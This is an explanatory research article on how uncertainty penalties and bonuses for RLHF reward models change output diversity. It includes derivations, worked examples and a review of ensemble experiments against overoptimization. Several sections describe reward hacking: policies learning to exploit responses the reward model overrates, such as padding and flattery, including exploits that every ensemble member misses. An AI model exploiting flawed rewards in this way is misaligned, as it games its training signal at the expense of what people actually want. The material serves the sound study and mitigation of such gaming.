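# How pessimism and optimism about uncertain rewards affect the diversity of language model outputs

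## Background: learned rewards, uncertainty and output diversity

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, a program that writes text one word fragment at a time, so that people prefer its responses. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and fine-tune it on example responses. They then ask people which of two responses is better and use the answers to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Finally, they train the language model by trial and error to produce responses with high numbers. In reinforcement learning, what is being trained is called the policy, which here means the language model's probabilities over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is the model before this final stage.

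The reward model approximates human judgement and scores some responses inaccurately, especially those unlike anything in its training data. Pessimism means scoring a response below its average estimated reward because the estimate is uncertain, and optimism means scoring it above the average for the same reason. Either changes which responses the trained model favours, so either could make its outputs more or less varied. Variety matters for story writing, brainstorming, and any problem where someone samples many attempts and keeps the best. But most research on pessimism aimed at quality, and few of the experiments measured variety.

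### From comparisons to rewards

Preference data are records of comparisons: a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the better one. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, for example, worked with about 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. No annotator ever writes down a score. The scores come from a statistical assumption that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two rewards:

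P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten to every reward does not change these probabilities, so a reward is meaningful only relative to that of another response to the same prompt. Fitting the model means adjusting r to maximize the probability of the observed labels.

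Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that reward modelling loses information about uncertainty. An annotator who is 51% sure that one summary is better gives the same label as one who is 99% sure. The fitted model then returns a single number per response, with no indication of how reliable that number is.

### The KL penalty and the spread of outputs

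Suppose developers trained the policy for reward alone. A single fixed reward always has a deterministic best policy (one response to each prompt, every time), as GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, remind their readers. Developers therefore usually add a cost for moving away from the reference policy, and the standard objective for a prompt x becomes:

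maximize over π: E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π(·|x)

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized.

This problem has an exact solution, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) has a short derivation. The negative of the KL divergence equals the entropy of π (a measure of how spread out its probabilities are) plus the average of log π_ref. So the objective is an average of r + β·log π_ref, plus β times the entropy. That function is strictly concave, which means it has one peak. Setting its derivative to zero, while the probabilities still sum to one, gives log π = log π_ref + r/β + a constant, or:

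π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)

The effect of β on variety is easiest to see by dividing the probabilities of two responses a and b, because the constant cancels:

π*(a|x)/π*(b|x) = [π_ref(a|x)/π_ref(b|x)]·exp([r(x,a) − r(x,b)]/β)

If the reference policy produces responses a and b equally often and a's reward is 0.5 higher, the optimal policy with β = 1 produces a about 1.6 times as often as b. With β = 0.1 the ratio is about 148, and with β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, it is about 22,000. Lowering β therefore moves the optimal policy from roughly the reference policy's spread of responses to almost always giving one answer, even when the difference in reward is modest. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this loss of variety follows from the objective itself, whichever algorithm is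 used. They also note that the reward does not make up for the reference policy rarely giving a good answer. If two answers have equal rewards and the reference policy favours one 99 to 1, the optimal policy does too at every β.

Real training may not reach the target policy π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains that any policy falls short of the best possible value by exactly β·KL(π ‖ π*), so improving the objective is the same as moving closer to π*. But a neural network may have no setting of its weights that reproduces π*. For rewards that only mark answers right or wrong, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that in that case a small β drives training towards policies with a few reliable answers, because as β shrinks, any gain in correctness eventually outweighs closeness to the reference.

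Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of β directly by training summarization models with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Contrary to the formula's prediction, higher penalties gave less varied outputs, and generally worse ones too. The paper offers no explanation. The runs lasted 750 steps and may not have ended near π*, so the formula's predictions about variety need checking against measurements.

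### Overoptimization and two kinds of doubt

Training against a learned reward tends to improve true quality at first. Later, the reward model's scores keep rising while true quality stalls and often starts to fall, which researchers call overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account, using a much larger model in place of human judges. The policy finds responses that the reward model overrates and produces more of them. Common symptoms include padding and flattery of the user's opinions. A KL penalty helps by keeping the policy near responses that resemble the training data, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that it fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not extremely rare.

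One approach is to identify where the reward model is uncertain and treat its scores there with more care. This uncertainty can be of two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the right reward that more data could remove. For example, if the reward model has seen few sonnets, its score for a sonnet is close to a guess. The other kind comes from differences of taste. If half of all readers prefer a rhymed version and half prefer free verse, more comparisons will only confirm the split. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%, but that figure alone doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness, hard questions or real differences of opinion. A single Bradley–Terry reward is also ambiguous, because a difference near zero between two responses may mean that people are evenly split or that the model has learned nothing about either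 response.

One way to tell these cases apart is to use a reward ensemble, in which several reward models score the same response and researchers treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data with identical settings except for the random seed, which changed the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. The five models should give similar scores when the data are sufficient to show what people prefer, or that their preferences are evenly split. When there is little relevant data, the initial weights have more influence and the scores vary more.

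Five models that start from the same pretrained network and see the same data may make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is not evidence that the score is right. Five models are also too few to estimate a variance precisely. Hahami and colleagues calculate a typical relative error of about 71%, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. An alternative is a Bayesian reward model, which keeps a probability distribution over the weights of its final layer and uses it to estimate the uncertainty of each score without extra copies of the model.

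### Where pessimism and optimism come from

Pessimism is an idea from offline reinforcement learning, where a learner has a fixed record of past decisions and cannot try anything new. For example, hospital records might show that one drug went to three patients, all of whom recovered, and another went to three thousand, of whom 80% recovered. Picking the highest observed recovery rate selects the first drug, whose result may well be luck, and there will be no new data to correct the error. The problem gets worse with many options, since the largest of many noisy estimates is usually an overestimate. A pessimistic learner therefore lowers its estimate for each option, by more when there is less evidence, and then chooses the option with the highest adjusted estimate. Hahami and colleagues connect RLHF to this literature. The settings are similar because developers commonly freeze the reward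 model while the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. In RLHF, pessimism usually means taking the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models (worst-case optimization, WCO) or subtracting a multiple λ of the ensemble's variance from its mean (uncertainty-weighted optimization, UWO).

Optimism comes from bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. If the gambler overrates a machine, playing it a few times exposes the error, but if they underrate one, they stop playing it and never find out. A sensible rule is therefore to score each machine at the top of its plausible range and play the one with the highest score, which will either be a good machine or teach the gambler something. This argument depends on continued feedback, so for language models it requires developers to keep collecting new preferences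 on the policy's current outputs. If the reward model is frozen, inflated scores are not corrected.

### What counts as diversity

Per-prompt diversity is how much repeated responses to one prompt differ from each other. Across-prompt diversity is how much style and format differ between responses to different prompts. Kirk and colleagues turned both into numbers with one procedure. They took 500 prompts and drew 16 responses to each. For any measure D that scores a set of texts, per-prompt diversity is the average of D over the 500 sets of 16, and across-prompt diversity is D applied once, to a set containing the first response to each prompt. A model can do badly on one and well on the other:

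- "Name a river", sampled three times: Danube, Danube, Danube.
- "Name a fruit", sampled three times: quince, quince, quince.

Per-prompt diversity here is as low as possible, while the answers to different prompts (Danube, quince) have no word in common. The reverse happens in style. A model might give different advice each time someone asks the same question, yet begin every answer to every question with the same cheerful opening and follow it with five bullet points.

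Several measures can serve as D. The simplest is distinct n-grams, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or word fragments. It is the number of different n-grams in the set divided by the total number, usually averaged over lengths one to five. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so researchers often use a version that corrects for length. Self-BLEU uses BLEU, an overlap score from machine translation, to compare each response with all the others in the set, so a high value means low diversity. Embedding similarity uses a network such as Sentence-BERT, which maps each text to a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and averages the similarity over pairs of responses. Some researchers report this average and others report one minus it, so a high value can mean either low or high diversity, depending on the paper.

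These measures can disagree. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares stories from a base model in the open Olmo 3 family with stories from the fully trained model built from it. The length-corrected n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the trained model's wording was more varied but its stories were much more similar.

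For tasks where answers are right or wrong, pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It depends on both quality and variety. If two models each score 50% with one attempt, a model that solves every problem half the time reaches about 94% with four attempts, while a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest stays at 50%. Karouzos and colleagues found a milder case on a set of programming problems. Olmo 3 Think beat Olmo 3 Instruct by 87.7% to 81.2% on the first attempt, but Instruct led by 98.2% to 95.7% with sixteen attempts.

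### Does preference training narrow outputs?

In an early systematic study, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduces output diversity, at least for summaries. They compared a 7-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after RLHF. Per-prompt diversity dropped substantially when measured with n-grams and embeddings, and across-prompt diversity dropped much less. A third measure, which counts how often responses contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful change. They also tested best-of-n, which samples n responses from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one with the highest reward. With n at 16, across-prompt diversity was similar to that of the fine-tuned model or higher, so the reward model alone does not account for the drop. On general instruction following they found no meaningful differences, which they attributed to using measures built for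 short texts and to RLHF making responses longer.

Later measurements also show that RLHF makes summaries less diverse, and they give more reason for concern about instruction following. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports per-prompt figures for ordinary RLHF on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. On summaries, distinct n-grams fell from 0.40 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.21 after RLHF, Self-BLEU rose from 0.13 to 0.34, and embedding similarity rose from 0.54 to 0.70. On instruction following, embedding similarity rose from 0.68 to 0.77, with only small changes in n-grams.

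The work on Olmo 3 makes it harder to say which training stage is responsible for lost diversity. Both the Think and Instruct models were trained with supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model), then reinforcement learning. Averaged over 15 tasks, Think lost 62% of the base model's embedding diversity in the supervised stage, where its examples came from only two other models, and DPO removed only 4 points more. Instruct, with broader examples, lost 38% in the supervised stage and another 23 points to DPO. DPO therefore had less diversity left to remove from Think than from Instruct. The reinforcement learning stage changed diversity by at most 5 points, but it rewarded checkable answers and used neither a learned reward model nor a KL penalty, so it is weak evidence about RLHF.

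Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much of the fall in diversity came from losing wrong answers and how much from narrowing among correct ones. On instructions with checkable format rules, 83% of the fall remained when they counted only correct outputs. On the programming problems less than 10% remained, so most of the variety that training removed there had come from incorrect programs.

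## How a penalty or a bonus for uncertainty changes the spread of outputs

The best policy under a KL penalty, π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), needs exactly one reward for each response. A reward ensemble gives several, and a Bayesian reward model gives a whole probability distribution, so developers who use either must turn a range of possible rewards back into one number. Hahami and colleagues derive that number, the effective reward r̃, in two ways. One derivation adds a bonus for uncertainty and the other subtracts a penalty, and the results differ only in their signs:

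r̃(x,y) = ±β·log E[exp(±r/β)]

Here E is the average over the developers' belief about the reward of response y. The paper is theoretical and includes no tests of language models, so the spreads of outputs below are calculated for the best policy.

Suppose two reward models score the same response, one at 0 and the other at 2, and β is 1. The obvious choice for r̃ is the average, 1. Developers get the same value if they average the whole training objective over their belief, because the reward enters the objective linearly and only its mean μ remains. A bonus or a penalty therefore needs some further assumption.

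### The bonus

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of new evidence. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence in favour of a response, and π* is the updated belief. They argue that a KL penalty preserves variety because the target is a revised version of the reference distribution, and that without the penalty the policy would collapse onto one response even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

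Hahami and colleagues extend this reading to a reward that nobody knows exactly:

1. They introduce a yes-or-no event O, "this response is optimal", and give it the probability exp(r/β). A probability cannot exceed 1, so they first shift all rewards to make the highest possible one 0.
2. Since r is unknown, they average over the belief, which gives O the probability E[exp(r/β)].
3. Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, gives π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·E[exp(r/β)].
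4. Matching this to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r̃/β) gives r̃ = β·log E[exp(r/β)].

The exponential function curves upwards, so an average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average. The effective reward is therefore at least μ, and exceeds μ whenever the reward is uncertain. In the small case, the exponentials are 1 and 7.39, their average is 4.19, and the logarithm of that average is 1.43.

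This bonus has the same sign as the one in bandit problems, but none of these four steps involves collecting information for later choices. The bonus comes entirely from step 1, where probability grows exponentially with reward, so the chance of a very high reward counts for more than an equal chance of a very low one. Hahami and colleagues call the result Bayes-optimal under that assumption if robustness is not a concern. They also concede that reading exp(r/β) as a probability is informal for a bell-shaped belief, which sets no upper limit on the reward, though the final formula still makes sense.

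### The penalty

For the other branch, suppose that the belief p about the reward may itself be wrong. An imaginary adversary replaces p with some other distribution Q that makes the response look bad, and pays β times the KL divergence between them for doing so:

r̃ = min over Q: E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p)

Setting the derivative with respect to Q(r) to zero, while the probabilities still sum to one, gives r + β·(log Q(r) + 1) − β·log p(r) = a constant. So the adversary's best choice is Q*(r) ∝ p(r)·exp(−r/β), which is the original belief tilted towards low rewards. Substituting Q* back in, the KL cost works out as −E_Q*[r] − β·log E[exp(−r/β)]. Its first term cancels the adversary's average reward, and what remains is the pessimistic branch:

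r̃ = −β·log E[exp(−r/β)]

In the small case, the adversary raises the weight on the score of 0 from 50% to 88%, which lowers the average reward to 0.24. Adding the adversary's penalty of 0.33 for changing the weight gives a total of 0.57. Pessimism lowers the reward by as much as optimism raised it, which happens whenever the belief is symmetric.

The identity is much older than RLHF. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) uses it to show that planning with a distrusted model of the world, where KL divergence measures the distrust, is equivalent to a particular kind of risk aversion. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, with a β that is the inverse of the one here, to choose among responses a model has already written, and the spread it penalizes is disagreement between human raters. The formula depends only on the spread of scores, so the penalty is the same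 whether that spread comes from ignorance or from differences of taste. The effects on variety differ, however, because more preference data should shrink the penalty for ignorance, while a response that divides readers will still be penalized.

Used alone, each reward model would multiply a response's reference probability by exp(r/β). In the small case the two factors are 1 and 7.39. Optimism uses their arithmetic mean, 4.19, averaging the rewards uses their geometric mean, 2.72, and pessimism uses their harmonic mean, 1.76. One very high score is therefore enough to make a response common under optimism, whereas pessimism limits a response's probability if even one model scores it very low.

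### Mean, WCO and UWO as special cases

Both branches expand into a series:

r̃ = μ ± σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) ± κ₄/(24β³) + …

Here σ² is the variance of the belief, κ₃ measures how lopsided it is, and κ₄ measures how heavy its tails are compared with those of a Gaussian (a bell curve). If the belief is Gaussian, every term after the variance term is zero, so the effective reward is exactly μ + σ²/(2β) under optimism and μ − σ²/(2β) under pessimism.

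The three ways of combining an ensemble's scores now follow from the pessimistic branch:

- **Mean.** As β grows, changing the belief becomes too expensive for the adversary, every term after μ vanishes, and the effective reward is the ensemble mean.
- **WCO.** For K reward models with scores R₁ to R_K, taking out the lowest score gives r̃ = R_min − β·log[(1/K)·Σ exp(−(R_i − R_min)/β)]. As β shrinks towards zero, every term with a score above the minimum disappears, the logarithm settles at a constant, and β times that constant goes to zero. Only the lowest score is left.
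- **UWO.** Subtracting λ times the variance is exactly right for a Gaussian belief, with λ = 1/(2β).

UWO can go badly wrong when the scores do not follow a bell curve. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten reward models, of which eight give a suspect response a high reward and two a low one. Suppose the scores are 4 and 0. The mean is then 3.2 and the variance 2.56, and the two versions of pessimism compare as follows:

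| β | Exact formula | Gaussian version (UWO with λ = 1/(2β)) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.06 | 3.07 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −9.60 |

At β = 1 the Gaussian penalty is too small. At any β below 0.4 it pushes the reward below 0, which is lower than any of the ten models scored the response. The Gaussian bonus can also push the reward outside the range of the models' scores. At β = 1 it raises the reward to 4.48, although no model scored the response above 4 and the exact formula gives 3.78.

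The β in the adversary's cost need not equal the β in the KL penalty on the policy. Hahami and colleagues use one value for both to avoid tuning an extra coefficient, but this makes the uncertainty penalty very strong when β is small. In the ratio of two responses' probabilities, a difference in mean reward contributes a factor of exp(Δμ/β), while a difference in variance contributes exp(−Δσ²/(2β²)). At β = 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.1 cuts a response's odds against a rival with no reward uncertainty by a factor of 7.4, which exactly cancels a lead of 0.1 in mean reward.

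Experimenters have used much milder penalties. Coste and colleagues set λ to 0.1 with a KL penalty of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may be compensating for inaccurate variances.

### Three responses, three situations

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference policy gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Let β = 1 and λ = 1/2, and let A and B always have a mean reward of 1 with no uncertainty. These numbers are made up for illustration. Entropy, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm), is 0 if the policy always gives the same response and 1.10 if it gives all three equally often. The reference policy has an entropy of 0.90.

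| Response C | Rule | C's effective reward | Shares of A / B / C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual and good: mean 2, variance 2 | Mean | 2 | 0.51 / 0.26 / 0.23 | 1.03 |
| | Pessimism | 1 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.90 |
| | Optimism | 3 | 0.37 / 0.18 / 0.45 | 1.04 |
| An exploit: mean 4, variance 4 | Mean | 4 | 0.21 / 0.10 / 0.69 | 0.82 |
| | Pessimism | 2 | 0.51 / 0.26 / 0.23 | 1.03 |
| | Optimism | 6 | 0.04 / 0.02 / 0.94 | 0.26 |
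| An exploit the models agree on: mean 4, variance 0 | All three | 4 | 0.21 / 0.10 / 0.69 | 0.82 |

In the first row, for example, multiplying 0.6 and 0.3 by exp(1) and 0.1 by exp(2) gives 1.63, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each by their total gives the shares.

When C is a good but unusual answer, the pessimistic penalty exactly cancels its advantage in mean reward. The trained policy therefore matches the reference policy, and its outputs are less varied than they would be with the mean reward alone. Optimism nearly doubles C's share of the outputs but barely changes the entropy, because C goes from somewhat rare to the most common response.

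The result reverses when C is an exploit, a response that the reward model overrates. With the plain average, C makes up more than two thirds of the outputs. Pessimism reduces its share to 23% and raises the entropy from 0.82 to 1.03, while under optimism almost all outputs are C. Even with pessimism, C is still more than twice as common as under the reference policy. Completely cancelling its lead in mean reward would require a variance of 6.

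If all the reward models overrate the exploit by the same amount, the variance is zero, so neither the penalty nor the bonus has any effect. Hahami and colleagues note that earlier work found ensemble members that fail together.

So neither method has a fixed effect on diversity. The effect depends on whether the uncertain response would otherwise be rare or dominant. In this example, A and B always stay in a ratio of two to one, so entropy depends only on C's share. Entropy rises until C's share reaches about 35% and falls after that. Pessimism always lowers C's share, so it makes the outputs less varied if C would have had less than 35% under the mean reward, and it can make them more varied if C would have had much more.

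The dividing line moves if C is a class of responses. Suppose a hundred responses share C's reference probability equally, each with the same mean and variance as before. Variation within the class now adds to the entropy, which peaks when the class has about 98% of the outputs. With the exploit's numbers, pessimism would then lower the entropy from 4.00 to 2.10, whereas it raised the entropy when C was a single response. Penalizing one stock phrase that the reward model overrates should therefore make the outputs more diverse, but penalizing a trick that has many wordings, such as padding an answer with plausible detail, may make them less diverse by the usual measures even as it improves them.

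A penalty for uncertainty should also be able to raise or lower diversity across prompts, though this is an inference from the same arithmetic. A flattering opening that scores well on every prompt makes answers to different questions look alike, so a penalty that suppresses it would raise across-prompt diversity. If the reward models are uncertain about every unfamiliar style, the penalty would instead push all answers towards familiar styles.

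All these spreads also depend on the KL penalty. The effective reward is still one fixed number per response, so without the penalty the best policy would collapse onto a single response, even under pessimism. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) nevertheless calls the KL penalty unnecessary once the reward is pessimistic. In its experiments, training without the penalty gave poor results with an ordinary reward model but good ones with a pessimistic reward model, even though the policy moved far from the reference. The paper takes this as a sign that the KL penalty is itself too pessimistic, because it excludes these good policies. But the paper compares only win rates and KL divergence, which don't show whether the outputs stayed diverse, since a policy far from the reference can produce either varied or repetitive outputs.

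### How far to trust the variance

The example treats the variances as known, but developers using an ensemble have to estimate them. Hahami and colleagues put the typical relative error at √(2/(K−1)) for K reward models with bell-shaped scores, which gives the 71% figure for five models. Reducing it to 20% would take 51 models. For C, the unusual good answer, the true variance is 2, and a typical error with five models puts the estimate at 0.6 or 3.4. Under pessimism, C's share would then be 18% or 5%, compared with 10% both with the correct variance and in the reference policy. Whether training makes a good answer more or less common would therefore depend on the reward models' random seeds. If developers freeze the reward models, the error also stays the same throughout training.

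The exact formula does not avoid the problem. When it is estimated from a few scores, the result is too high on average, and so not pessimistic enough. This bias grows as the scores spread out relative to β. When β is small, a single low score also dominates the result. Hahami and colleagues recommend the Gaussian version as the default because five or ten models are too few to estimate the later terms of the series reliably. But the Gaussian version can be far off at small β, as the ten-model example shows, so neither estimate is reliable there.

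The zero point of each reward model is a less obvious source of error. Zou and colleagues note that adding a constant to every score leaves the size of the penalty unchanged. This is true if the constant is the same for all the models, but separately trained models can have different constants. Suppose one model scores A at 0 and C at 1, and another scores A at 0 and C at 3, so they agree on A and disagree on C. Subtracting 2 from all of the second model's scores changes none of the preferences it predicts, but its scores are now −2 for A and 1 for C. The models now appear to agree on C and disagree on A, so pessimism would penalize the wrong response. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, handles this by adding a term to the training loss that keeps each model's scores centred on zero. According to the paper, other researchers often miss this step.

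Even a precise variance is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning large where the reward model is likely to be wrong and small elsewhere. Hahami and colleagues attribute poor calibration partly to labels that omit the annotator's confidence. They recommend collecting that confidence and training on it with the Brier score (the squared difference between predicted and stated probabilities). This is easy with AI judges, because developers can ask them for a confidence figure.

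*RewardUQ* offers some evidence on how well calibrated current methods are. It compared two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, and a Bayesian final layer on a standard test set of preferences. For the two model sizes it examined in detail, 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, predicted preference probabilities were within about ten percentage points of the observed rates on average, and the upper and lower bounds were off by less than one point. No method was best in every case. Methods that freeze the underlying network did much better when that network had already been trained to score responses, whereas most earlier studies started from general-purpose models.

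These results come from a fixed test set. The study deliberately left out policy training, during which the policy moves towards responses unlike those in the data. The test of the bounds also counts an error only when the observed rate falls outside them, so bounds that are too wide get a perfect score. A reward model that estimated twice the correct variance everywhere could pass, and UWO would then subtract twice the correct penalty.

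## Coste and colleagues: penalizing disagreement to stop overoptimization

A reward model can be well calibrated on a fixed set of responses and still fail once a policy is trained to maximize its scores. In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles reduce this problem, in what they describe as the first study to use them against overoptimization in RLHF. They measured the quality of the outputs but not their diversity. Later work on reward ensembles still builds on their three rules for combining rewards (mean, WCO and UWO) and their experimental design.

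### A large reward model in place of people

Overoptimization is hard to study with human judges, because people would have to rate the outputs at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses from a policy, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for validation and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the outputs were improving.

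They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and found that two simple curves fitted well:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d·(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes the early gains and b the later losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could be optimized further before the score fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it predicted the new scores well when they tested it with n up to 60,000.

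They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it after extra length stops helping.

Coste and colleagues rebuilt this design with open models. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, which they first fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers to everyday instructions. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for RLHF experiments. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. To create the proxies' training data, the policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts and the gold model ranked them. The researchers also made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Each ensemble had five proxies.

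Wrong labels of this kind imitate careless annotators, but not annotators who share a preference, for example for confident-sounding answers. A shared preference could give all five proxies the same bias, so the design probably favours ensembles somewhat. Gao and colleagues also warned that synthetic results might not transfer to real settings, because reward models resemble one another, and that a gold model cannot reveal any mismatch between people's labels and what they actually want.

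### Best-of-n: most of the gain came from averaging

Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged and uses the ensemble only to choose which of n responses to keep. Suppose five proxies score one answer at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and another at 3.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The mean rule keeps the second answer, by 1.1 to 1.0, because one proxy scored it 3.5. WCO compares the lowest scores, 0.9 and 0.4, and keeps the first. UWO with λ = 0.5 subtracts half the variance from the mean, which leaves the first answer at almost exactly 1.0 and the second at about 0.38, so it also keeps the first.

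Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 GPU hours for generation and scoring. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold score over the single-proxy average by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. (The abstract gives the larger figure as "up to 70%".) WCO and UWO showed no overoptimization, but the mean rule overoptimized with noisy labels. The clean-label result is weaker evidence that ensembles prevent overoptimization, because the researchers found overoptimization hard to observe without label noise, even with a single proxy.

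The percentages also look larger than the practical difference. A reward has no natural zero, so a percentage gain depends on where the scale starts. The paper's win rates avoid this problem. They show how often the gold model prefers the ensemble's final answer to a single proxy's answer, with 50% meaning no difference. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, best-of-n win rates were 57.8% for the mean, 58.3% for WCO and 58.2% for UWO. For the smallest and largest proxies, also with noisy labels, the results were:

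| Proxy size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, UWO | PPO, mean | PPO, UWO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Most of the best-of-n gain therefore came from having several proxies, and the penalty added between half a point and four points. The penalty added more in PPO, about seven or eight points.

### PPO: a small KL penalty finishes the job

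PPO (proximal policy optimization) samples responses from the policy, scores them, and makes small updates to the policy that raise the probability of responses that scored better than expected. The score is the ensemble's reward minus the usual KL penalty. PPO is a harder test than choosing among responses from a fixed policy, because it can keep moving the policy towards responses that the proxy mistakenly scores highly for thousands of steps.

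Without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO reduced overoptimization over 3,000 steps but did not eliminate it. With a small penalty of β = 0.01, they prevented overoptimization with no notable loss in gold score. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, twenty times larger, to stop overoptimization, and its final score was considerably lower as a result. WCO and UWO matched or beat the average single proxy at every penalty strength tested. In a run of 10,000 steps with noisy labels, the ensembles' gold scores stayed stable, and raising the noise to 35% did not remove their advantage.

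Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty was no better than stopping training early. It made the gold score settle sooner but did not improve it at a given KL divergence. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings. The result is compatible with Coste and colleagues' findings, because in their experiments a strong penalty on a single proxy also behaves like stopping too soon. With an ensemble, the small penalty only has to prevent exploitation that the ensemble's disagreement does not reveal.

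Coste and colleagues tracked how much the five proxies disagreed about the policy's outputs during training. With clean labels, the variance almost tripled under the mean rule and rose only slightly under UWO. With noisy labels, it started much higher, then grew about 2.5 times under the mean rule and by about 20% under UWO with λ = 0.1. This is direct evidence that the penalty kept the policy away from responses on which the proxies disagreed.

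### The penalty strength and the number of models

Coste and colleagues found that an uncertainty penalty weight of λ = 0.5 was best for best-of-n, but most reasonable values worked well, with and without label noise. They suggest that developers may not need to tune it. Ensemble size mattered more. Four proxy reward models did noticeably better than three, and a fifth usually added little.

Correlated errors would produce this kind of levelling off. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) use the standard formula σ²·[1/J + ρ·(J−1)/J] for the error variance of an average of J models, where each model's error has variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. If ρ is 0.5, averaging three models reduces the error variance to 67% of a single model's, four to 63% and five to 60%, but adding more models can never bring it below 50%.

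An ensemble also removes the need to guess which single proxy is safe. Among five 44-million-parameter proxies that differed only in their random seeds, the one with the worst validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with better losses did. Small differences in loss between near-identical models are apparently a poor guide to robustness. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust, but they compared a much wider range of model and data sizes.

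### What a gold score can show about variety

Coste and colleagues report gold scores, KL divergence, win rates, disagreement between proxies, and some sample answers. None of these results measures per-prompt or across-prompt diversity.

The gold model scores one response at a time, and researchers average the scores, so the result doesn't measure diversity. If users ask for a café name, a policy that always answers "The Copper Kettle" gets the same average as one that picks from fifty names that score equally well. This matters in practice because diversity can fall as reward rises. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that output diversity fell steadily while reward rose during reinforcement learning of a language model.

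*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* found that training on high-reward examples narrowed the model's choice of first token much more than training on low-reward examples did.

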